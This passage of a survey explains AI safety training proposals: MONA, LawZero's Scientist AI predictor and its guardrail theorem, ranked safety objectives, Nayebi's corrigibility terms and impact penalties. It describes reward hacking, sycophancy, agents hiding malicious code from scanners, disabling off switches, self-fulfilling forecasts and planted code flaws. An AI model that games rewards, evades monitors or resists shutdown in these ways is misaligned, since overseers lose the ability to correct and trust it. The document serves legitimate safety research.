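| Forecasts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Rejects useful steps that they couldn't follow up |
| Forecasts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Rejects useful steps whose purpose they can't see |
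| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may predict a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the score | The agent can nudge them into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation earns approval |
| Has the agent finish the task in the real world | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

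They expect that it will often be right to forecast a step's usefulness without seeing what the agent does next. But even without a simulation, an overseer's approval can depend on the outcomes they expect. Filan pointed out that the danger comes from an overseer who correctly predicts a good result but doesn't see the bad way it will come about. A supervisor at the support company might know from past data that conversations mentioning an account problem early on tend to end with five stars. If they approve the hint for that reason, MONA will reinforce it. An overseer who didn't know about this pattern would have no reason to approve the hint, and one who also knew how the agent would get the five stars would object.

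Delegation creates the same difficulty. An overseer may know that another company or program will achieve whatever target the agent gives it, without knowing how. Lindner agreed that approving such a step makes the reward depend on the outcome again, and said the team had no general solution.

### Learning the approval

The camera experiment calculated approval from perfect knowledge of the intended behaviour, which a real developer wouldn't have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this with a learned approver made of two simple classifiers. One predicts how likely an action is to belong to intended behaviour, and the other how likely it is to belong to hacking. The approval is the difference between the two predictions.

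| Training | Hacked | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from data the original team released, so they confirm what that data contains but don't replicate the experiment. The run with the best learned approver was far smaller, with 1,536 training steps compared with about a million. Heath ran most of the new configurations only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it, so the absence of hacking is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The 11.9% is equally weak evidence that learned approval can't work, because longer training might have raised it.

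The design also loses part of MONA's appeal. Training a classifier to recognise a hack requires examples of it, whereas MONA is supposed to help when the overseer can't recognise the hack.

### Hacks that MONA doesn't prevent

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, agents sometimes wrote code that recognised each test's input and returned the expected answer, which the researchers discouraged with the length penalty. Sycophancy is a more familiar example, since a flattering reply can earn a high rating immediately. Lindner said that training chatbots on ratings of individual replies is already close to MONA, which suggests that MONA wouldn't cure the sycophancy such training produces. The support chatbot could also still earn five stars by saying in its last message that it had just fixed a fault the user hadn't noticed.

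Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch, because one step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer or reach a situation that people don't understand. This depends on what counts as a step. A single message is fairly easy to check, but if a step is a week of unsupervised work, it could contain a whole multi-step hack. Lindner suggested choosing the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo. That step may get very short as models become more capable.

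A model may still attempt a multi-step hack out of habit or because of an objective it has already learned. MONA can train away the hack's first step only if the overseer scores that step below the alternatives, as happened with the agent that began by blocking the camera. A model already planning a hack could therefore choose first steps that the overseer would like.

### What developers would give up

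An agent trained on approval won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why its steps are good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made the move difficult or impossible to learn.

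Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example overstated the loss of capability. Commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it, and Lee took it seriously when he returned to the board. People can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had. Lindner similarly finds research proposals much easier to judge than to write. Filan suggested measuring the loss by training a Go program on the judgment of a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpassed that amateur. There are no results of this kind from realistic tasks, so nobody knows how much capability a system would lose under MONA.

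This drawback matters because developers often train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, by rewarding only the final result. This lets a model discover useful ways of thinking that no person would have suggested. Under MONA, an overseer would have to judge each part of the reasoning without knowing whether the answer was right, and an odd but productive line of thought might receive little reward. Where software can check the result reliably, as with a formal mathematical proof, a developer would give up these discoveries for very little added safety. MONA is more useful for tasks such as research or running a business, where a high score is weaker evidence of good work.

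Some developers already reward individual steps of reasoning, a method called process supervision. But they usually still train the model to maximise the total reward across all steps, so a later reward can reinforce an earlier step. The ordinary agents in the coding and loan experiments also received rewards at each step, but they still hacked the reward.

Lindner suggested letting agents on long tasks work for perhaps an hour instead of a day before judging whether their approach was good. A day's work would need up to 24 judgments instead of one. Agents sometimes learned faster with MONA because it reinforced good first steps directly, but Lindner expected the effort of producing approval to outweigh any savings in computation.

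Competition makes MONA harder for companies to accept, because agents trained with it will almost always earn less of the measured reward than agents trained the ordinary way. Its benefit is largely that it avoids hacks the company wouldn't have noticed. In the coding task, a developer who looked only at the training reward would have chosen the agent that wrote worse code.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited and developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives reason to doubt that the harm is still limited, though it doesn't show that MONA would have prevented the break-in.

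The MONA paper makes an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all. It compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. For example, an agent rewarded for profit might discover that it can make money by sending ransomware, and a scanner might catch the malicious code. If the developer penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary training can teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns extra credit only if the overseer can see a good reason for it.

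## Training a predictor that is never rewarded for outcomes

MONA ignores what happens after a step, but it still rewards the step for how useful an overseer expects it to be. A proposal called Scientist AI would remove that reward too. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The predictor's training ignores the effects of its answers. Yoshua Bengio leads the work at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in June 2025.

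*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the design as an alternative to building ever more capable agents. Such a predictor could help scientists with research, check the actions of less trustworthy agents, and help build more advanced AI safely. Earlier work on oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions, was mostly about how to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas Bengio's group wants to train one that is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

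### Intelligence without goals

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing.
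- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

A system is agentic to the extent that it has intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Scientist AI is designed to restrict the last two while being as intelligent as possible. Its predictor can only give probabilities. A separate generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and it doesn't have to be trustworthy because the predictor evaluates its output.

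raymond d, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks the proposal separates agents from non-agents too sharply. A program that merely classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its outputs as moves. The support chatbot has the same problem, since its scorer only makes predictions. A perfectly honest scorer would still put the manipulative reply first if manipulation really did keep users talking longest. Honest predictions are therefore not enough for safety, and a lot depends on what the surrounding software does with them.

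### Recording who said what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage pipeline: recording the data, training the predictor and releasing its answers.

In the recording stage, software rewrites raw text as statements that are either true or false. It records measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs as facts. It records nearly everything else as a statement that someone said something, with the source and date. If a Flat Earth Society page contains the claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the dataset records only that the claim appeared there. The same method handles text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false.

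An ordinary language model learns to continue text as its human writers would, so it may also pick up their habits of flattery, deception and self-preservation. The predictor instead has to explain why people wrote what they did, and whenever it explains a claim, it must also estimate whether the claim is true. Users can then ask whether a claim is true rather than what a person would say about it.

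### Training towards a Bayesian posterior

The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with initial beliefs (the prior) and updating them correctly on the data. Suppose the predictor initially gives a product a 50% chance of being safe, and the manufacturer then says it's safe. If manufacturers say this about all safe products and 90% of unsafe ones, the probability rises only to about 53%. Next, an independent laboratory reports a hazard. If laboratories report hazards for 5% of safe products and 60% of unsafe ones, the probability falls to about 8%.

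Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every statement. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train a neural network on an objective that is lowest when the network's answers match the posterior. A component called the Explainer would suggest intermediate statements that help answer a question, much as a proof sketch helps a reader judge a theorem. The predictor would estimate how likely those statements are and average over them.

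"Honest" here means that the answers reflect the data and the prior and aren't chosen strategically, though they can still be wrong. A network trained mostly on people's claims about safety also may not interpret "this product is safe" correctly. It might learn to report what careful experts would say, including any mistakes they share. Bengio and colleagues expect a true statement to explain many different records better than any substitute, but they treat this as an assumption that needs testing.

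They also acknowledge that the network might know things it can't express in words. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that the system might withhold such knowledge but wouldn't lie. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it really believes.)

### Consequence invariance

Training has consequence invariance if the real-world effects of a model's outputs never influence it. In the strict form that Bengio and colleagues require, neither real nor predicted effects may help decide which predictor training favours. This rules out:

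- reinforcement learning from users' ratings or from success at a task
- rewarding an answer because an overseer forecasts that it will be useful, as MONA does
- penalising a predictor because its answers led to harm, however well-meant the penalty
- choosing between saved versions of a predictor by how accurate they proved after release.

The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including the effects of its own answers. Training can penalise it for forecasts that differ from the posterior, but not for causing an outcome that somebody dislikes. Developers can add records of what happened after release to a later training run as ordinary data.

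The formal definition uses a relabelling of possible futures, σ, which leaves the past alone and doesn't change any probabilities in the prior. If Q is a predictor and σQ is the same predictor with the futures relabelled, the training objective J must satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ).

For example, σ might swap heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. An objective that favours predictors whose answers lead to heads would give a different score after the swap, so it fails the test.

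In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves up or down a number line one step at a time. Its chance of moving up equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. A predictor could steer the counter to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. It would then forecast 75% at both −5 and +5. But the line is symmetrical, so a consequence-invariant predictor's forecasts at −5 and +5 must add up to 100%, which rules this strategy out.

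The predictor can still steer the counter to zero, because forecasting 75% at −5 and 25% at +5 passes the test. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to be invariant, because a partly trained predictor will make uneven errors. They say even this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

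### Self-fulfilling predictions

Rewarding a predictor for being right about the future can give it a reason to influence the outcome. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose.

An AI could do something similar just by publishing a forecast. Suppose that if it gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it gives a 99% chance, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A common scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to what happened. The average penalty is 0.20 for the calm forecast and 0.06 for the alarming one. A predictor trained on the scores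 of its published forecasts would learn to cause bank runs, because a collapse is easier to predict.

Bengio's group first suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. Critics replied that such predictions would be less accurate, because people will act on them in the real world. In the 2026 design, the predictor instead estimates what would happen if the system released a given forecast. A forecast q is consistent if

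q = the predicted probability of the event, given that the system releases q.

Forecasts of 5% and 99% are both consistent for the bank. Training favours neither, so the surrounding software chooses between them using a written rule that people can audit, such as picking the forecast that leads to less harm. The system then influences the world on purpose, but through a rule its designers chose.

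This solution needs accurate answers to "what if we released this?", and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem. The safety theorem also covers only a single predictor, and raymond d argues that hypothetical questions of this kind stop working if AI systems collude. For example, a forecast that assumes one copy of the predictor has no influence might still help another copy that does.

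### The guardrail rule

Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of some specified harm if the system answers and if it abstains. The rule compares their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The system withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if it answers − log-odds of harm if it abstains ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. The table shows how this works with α = 2.

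| Risk if it abstains | Risk if it answers | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6 | Released |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 | Withheld |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 2.3 | Withheld |
| 10% | 40% | 1.8 | Released |

LawZero describes a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If abstaining carried a 0.1% risk of harm, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by about 6, so the user would get no prediction.

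The last row of the table is less reassuring because the rule can allow a large increase in a risk that is already high. The rule is strict about tiny risks because log-odds measure relative changes when risks are small. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten answers each raise the log-odds by 1, the rule releases all of them, although together they could take the risk from 0.1% to about 96%. According to Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared package service before and during the break-in at Hugging Face. A single note in a shared folder would probably have raised the estimated risk of a break-in very little. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, called A, on the risk from the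 whole series of answers. The rule for single answers doesn't guarantee that the guardrail would stay within this limit, even if the predictor matched the posterior exactly, so they have to assume that it would in that case.

### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than A compared with never answering. These probabilities come from the posterior, so a harm that the data gives no reason to expect doesn't count.

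Sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. The theorem says that at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. Whichever band training ends up in, at most a fraction C × R of the predictors there are dangerous, so the overall chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is also at most C × R. If C were 1,000 and R were one in a trillion, that chance would be at most one in a billion. If R were instead one in 1,000, the limit would be 100%, which rules nothing out. Nobody can calculate R or C directly, so the case for safety depends on the arguments that both are small.

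Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous messages. If 1% of the predictors in a band would wrongly approve any given message, and these errors were independent, the fraction approving all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

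They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. Neural networks often make the same mistake repeatedly. A predictor that has learned to overlook one warning sign, such as flattery that isolates a user from friends, could misjudge every message where that sign matters. If one predictor in 100 had this blind spot, R would be at least 1%. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad behaviour spreads to unrelated situations, also suggests that a network's errors can be correlated without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, but expect it to conflict with other things the predictor has to get right.

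A predictor could also fail more simply, by giving the same estimate whether or not an action goes ahead. The guardrail depends on the difference between these two estimates, so it would approve everything. An untrained network whose estimates hardly respond to the question would behave roughly this way. This is fairly harmless when the network's own answers are equally uninformative, but it would be dangerous if the same rule controlled a capable agent. R would then be close to 1 in the worst bands. A more detailed version of the theorem weights each band by how likely training is to end there, which would help if training reliably gets past this stage.

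A well-trained predictor would be in the remaining bands, which are close to the posterior. Random weights almost never produce a predictor this accurate, so researchers can't estimate R in these bands just by initialising many networks and counting the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim.

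The argument that C is small depends on consequence invariance. Training doesn't reward dangerous predictors for the harm they cause, so it could favour them only by accident, for example if they were easier for the training algorithm to reach. The objective must also give some minimum weight to questions about harm, so that training penalises wrong answers to the questions the guardrail relies on. This is an advantage over training on users' approval, which can directly reward manipulation. But the argument is only about incentives, and nobody has measured how much training increases the dangerous fraction by accident.

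The argument for the end of training is simpler. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the posterior, and the system is then safe if the guardrail is adequate for the posterior. More computing power would make such a system safer, but greater capability can make a maximiser catastrophic, as Marklund and colleagues prove.

### What the theorem leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the theorem as part of a formal case that rests on assumptions, and not as an absolute guarantee. It addresses one danger, a predictor that develops hidden goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues exclude several others:

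- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- misuse by people, such as asking an honest predictor how to make a weapon
- data that someone has selected in order to steer the predictor's answers
- agents that other developers, or LawZero itself, build around the predictor.

The design specifies what the recording stage must achieve but doesn't include a finished algorithm for it. This is a big gap, because the software has to determine which of billions of statements to record as facts. If it recorded a company's safety claim as a fact, the predictor would treat the claim as settled. When it is unclear whether a statement is a fact, the software is meant to record only that someone said it. This limits the risk but gives the predictor fewer facts to learn from.

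raymond d raises another problem. Several models of the world might fit the data equally well while giving different answers to the questions people care about. A superintelligent system could choose among them to suit itself, and nobody would be able to tell. In principle the posterior prevents this, because it averages over all the models that fit and so leaves nothing to choose. A real network only approximates that average, however, and the freedom returns wherever the approximation is poor.

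A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a more modest case for the design, arguing that training is more likely to create a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, especially distant ones, and if the system interacts closely with the world. The risk would be high for an AI trained to raise a company's share price over several years. It is noticeably lower for today's language models, and lowest for a predictor scored only on its answers. This supports Scientist AI as a way to reduce risk even if the theorem's numbers turn out to be unhelpful.

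### Competing with agents

Companies want AI that does things, so they might choose agents over a predictor that only answers questions. Some forum critics add that the predictor would be worse at science, because people learn cause and effect by running experiments. The dataset can include the results of past experiments, and Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding software to search databases or run simulations. But they don't allow training that rewards the predictor for what its experiments achieve. It is unknown whether such a predictor can match an agent that learns by trial and error.

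In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Bengio gave a short-term answer to the demand for agents, which is that the predictor could check the actions of existing ones. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that tries to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the fault, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness, and the installation would go ahead only if the risks were low enough.

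LawZero wants to later turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. This brings back the problem of optimising a flawed proxy, because an agent that tries enough harmful plans will probably find one that the predictor wrongly approves. Bengio recognised this danger and compared it to jailbreaking, in which people search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. His main defence is to have the predictor estimate how reliable each answer is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. That helps only if the predictor can identify those questions, and an agent searching for loopholes will tend to find the ones it answers confidently but wrongly.

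Bengio said that research on the agent was under way and that similar mathematics would give it the same kind of guarantee, but the published theorem doesn't cover the agent. Lu and Bengio recommend using the predictor alongside other controls, such as limited permissions and independent checks.

### No tested prototype yet

LawZero doesn't appear to have published any test of a trained Scientist AI by late 2026. Its July statement proposed experiments but reported no results. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero needed to train and evaluate the core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

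Researchers could test some of the assumptions on a small scale before then. The full design starts from random weights, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model with their data and objective could provide early evidence. Researchers could ask the fine-tuned model whether a claim is true and, separately, whether a given person would make it. If it gave the same answer to both questions even for claims that many people believe but good measurements contradict, the recording stage would have failed at its main purpose.

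## Ranking safety above the task inside the objective

LawZero's planned agent would have to meet a safety goal while pursuing its task, so its designers must decide how to combine the two. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the task reward whenever the agent does something unsafe. But a large enough task reward can outweigh a fixed penalty, and several designs try to prevent this.

### Penalties and constraints

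Suppose the support chatbot earns one point for each predicted minute of conversation and loses five points for a manipulative reply. If a manipulative reply would keep the user talking for 20 minutes and the best honest one for eight, the manipulative reply still scores higher, with 15 points to eight. A penalty of 15 points would fix this case, but not one where the manipulative reply would keep the user talking for 30 minutes.

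A constraint removes unsafe options from the competition. The usual form of a constrained decision problem is to maximise

expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d,

where the cost might be 1 for each manipulative reply and d is the limit. No amount of reward justifies exceeding the limit, but an agent can still use its whole allowance where that pays best. With d = 0.01, the chatbot could manipulate the most profitable 1% of users, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target the few users who rewarded harmful replies. To prevent this, the designer has to set d to zero or apply the constraint to every single action.

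Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, examines when softer rules give the same protection as a veto. A fixed penalty can be enough if the task reward has an upper limit and the penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain. Multiplying each option's value by a safety score between 0 and 1 doesn't give the same protection, because an option worth 1,000 with a safety score of 0.01 comes to 10, which beats a perfectly safe option worth 5.

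### Filtering before optimising

Zhou and colleagues propose a rule that filters the options before optimising:

1. Work out which constraints apply in the current context.
2. Remove every action that breaks any of them.
3. Among the remaining actions, pick the one that does best on ordinary preferences such as helpfulness and style.

The same action can be fine for one user and wrong for another. Summarising a document is harmless if the user owns it, but may breach someone's privacy if it contains another person's data. Zhou and colleagues prove that no fixed set of weights can handle both cases if the candidate actions get the same scores in each, because a weighted sum would then rank them the same way. Adjusting the weights therefore doesn't help until someone identifies the fact that distinguishes the two cases and includes it in the scores.

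When every option breaks a constraint, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the system ask for clarification, admit uncertainty, request confirmation, refuse, or pass the decision to a person. These responses work well when delay is harmless, as it usually is for a billing question.

Balogh's rule covers cases where delay also does harm. It permits actions with a safety score of at least 0.5, or only the highest-scoring actions if none reach 0.5. In one of Balogh's simulated worlds, an agent has to bring water to a thirsty person before a deadline, and the water may be poisoned. Giving poisoned water scores 0 and missing the deadline scores 0.2. With two steps left, the agent can replace the water and still arrive in time. With one step left, it can't do both, so the rule makes it miss the deadline.

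Networks that used a learned version of this rule caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. The worlds were tiny and Balogh fixed the definition of harm in advance, so the experiment gives little evidence about settings where harm is hard to define. Zhou and colleagues report no experiments. They warn that overly broad constraints would make a system refuse harmless requests, and that the component choosing the constraints could fail on unfamiliar requests.

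### Turning a ranking into weights

Under lexicographic priority, an agent compares options on safety first and uses the task reward only to break ties. If safety is a precise number, exact ties almost never happen. An agent choosing between options with safety scores of 0.912 and 0.911 would give up any amount of useful work for the extra 0.001.

Designers can approximate the ranking with a weighted sum, w × safety + task reward. Suppose a violation lowers the safety score by at least 0.05 and the task reward lies between 0 and 1. An agent can gain at most 1 in task reward from a violation, so the ranking holds if w × 0.05 is greater than 1, or w is greater than 20.

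This assumes that the safety scores are accurate. Suppose a safe action should score 0.90 and a violation 0.85, but the first score is 0.03 too low and the second 0.03 too high. The scores become 0.87 and 0.88, so the violation looks safer. Raising the weight on safety makes this worse because it increases the violation's advantage in the objective. If errors never exceed 0.01, a gap of at least 0.03 remains and a weight above 33.3 is enough.

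Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a general version of this. If unsafe actions gain at most B and incur a penalty of at least κ before weighting, a weight of B/κ is enough. Errors in the scores can reduce κ by up to twice their total size.

### Nayebi's five ranked terms

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses weights to rank five terms in an agent's objective. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown, doesn't try to cause or prevent its own shutdown, builds only agents that also accept shutdown, and otherwise does its job. Nayebi studies this in an "off-switch game", where the agent can act immediately and bypass the off switch, wait for a human to approve the action or shut it down, or switch itself off.

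The table lists the terms from highest to lowest priority, with the measures Nayebi suggested for language models.

| Term | Score | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | Probability of producing the token that ends a reply |
| Access to the off switch | Minus the expected change in whether the switch works | Estimated influence of the agent on the switch |
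| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | Factual accuracy, checked against retrieved documents |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other goals | Distance between the model's internal representations |
| Task | Usefulness, from −B to B | An ordinary reward model |

Let α₁ to α₅ be the weights, in decreasing order, and let c be the smallest impact penalty above zero. Nayebi requires

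α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₄ > (2B/c) × α₅.

With B = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet these conditions. Acting without approval instead of waiting then loses the agent 68 points, because the deference term falls from +34 to −34. It can gain at most 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 2 for the task. These total 67, so waiting still scores higher. Acting gains nothing on the switch term, because waiting already gets the best possible score on it.

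The design is therefore a set of penalties large enough to work as constraints. A task reward outside the range set by the limit B could break the ranking.

### What the theorems guarantee

If the terms are exact and the agent optimises perfectly, it always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact as low as possible. It pursues the task only within those limits. Nayebi proves this by showing that, for any policy that sometimes breaks a rule, replacing each violation with the compliant choice raises the total score.

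For a single decision with imperfect terms, the bound is

probability of failure ≤ (p + 4m) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

Here m is the largest error in the total score, and p is how far the agent's planning falls short of the best possible. The three Δs are the margins by which deference, truthfulness and low impact win. With the weights above, they are 1, 21 and 0.1.

Suppose planning is perfect and the only flaw is an error of 0.01 in the deference term. Multiplied by the term's weight, the error shifts the total by 0.34, and the formula then gives an upper bound of 1,500% on the probability of failure, which guarantees nothing. Multiplying the four safety weights by ten lowers the bound only to about 126%, because larger weights also magnify the error. With the larger weights and an error of 0.001, the bound is about 13%.

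Nayebi's abstract describes terms learned to a given mean-squared error, but the proofs need a limit on the largest error in any situation, which is much harder to establish. A truthfulness measure that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about one unusual reply, and an optimiser may find that reply.

The theorem for many steps is weaker still. It requires each margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (for B = 1), where γ is the discount on later rewards. This is possible only for discounts below 1/10, because the low-impact margin can't exceed that term's own weight, and the weights must add up to more than 4.5 times that weight, since the three terms ranked above it need larger ones. Nayebi gives 1/3 as the best achievable limit. With a discount below 1/10, a reward two steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value, and the bound for a ten-step task includes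 a factor of more than a billion. For larger discounts, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards.

An agent that defers can still do harm if the human approves everything. Nayebi gives an example of this, and proves that the agent benefits people only if we also assume they shut it down whenever shutdown looks better. The guarantee also covers copies the agent makes of itself, if they inherit the same five terms. No general procedure can determine whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever misbehave, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

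Nayebi's first version called the framework implementable, but the published version says it isn't a ready-made solution for current language models. The first version lists several limitations. The suggested measures of honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but extending them to agents that work for hours would need richer data. Designers still have to set the gaps between weights by hand, and the current impact term can't handle the number of possible actions in robotics and programming. Nayebi also wants the guarantees to fit policy requirements such as audit trails.

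Very small impacts are also a problem, because the required weight grows without limit as c approaches zero. The published version suggests rounding impacts up to fixed steps or ignoring those below a threshold. Ignoring them would let an agent cause many small impacts without penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Nayebi's low-impact term adapts a method called attainable utility preservation. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, explains the idea behind it. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also preserve what its designers care about. In state s, an action a earns

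R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ is the best total the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step.

Suppose the agent that had to free up shared storage has two auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Deleting another team's file lowers one score to 4 and raises the other to 12. The changes add up to 8, which is 0.4 of the total score of 20 for doing nothing. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.67, the deletion reduces the agent's reward by about 0.27 points, which a larger task reward could outweigh. The method therefore ranks safety above the task only if a designer gives the penalty enough weight, as Nayebi does.

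The formula counts increases as well as decreases because an agent can gain abilities in ways its designers wouldn't want. For example, an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

Turner tested the method in five small grid puzzles, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The full method looked nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the puzzle. The table compares it with an ordinary agent and three variants.

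| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary agent | Looks one step ahead | Counts only decreases | Compares with never having acted | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off switch | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
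| Stopping a pallet from reaching a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The one-step variant failed the off-switch test because its penalty understated delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step is worth 249, so the penalty reflects a difference of only one point. A comparison over more steps would include the shutdown that results from continuing to do nothing.

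The variant that was penalised for differences from a world where it had never acted saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the variant had never acted, so leaving it intact would have kept adding to the penalty.

Turner found that as few as five random goals were enough. But when λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and reduced its score on every auxiliary goal to zero. Turner also reports success in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Both kinds of environment are far simpler than an office computer, where nobody has a perfect model of what an action will do.

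### Impact penalties on language-model agents

Overman and Bayati adapted the penalty for language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from other models. The penalty adds up how much each model's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default. After each decision, the system receives feedback on whether the action was harmful and adjusts λ to keep the rate of harm near a chosen target.

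In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch served as the default. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch.

| Rule | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
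| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system tracked its targets well, but this doesn't show that the overseers were very good at spotting flaws. A company that ignored the overseers and picked the thorough patch at random 9% of the time would also get flaws in 5% of cases, and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. Overman and Bayati's method solved 14.3%, a difference of two or three problems out of 300. The method also relies on finding out afterwards whether each patch was harmful, and Overman and Bayati say it isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

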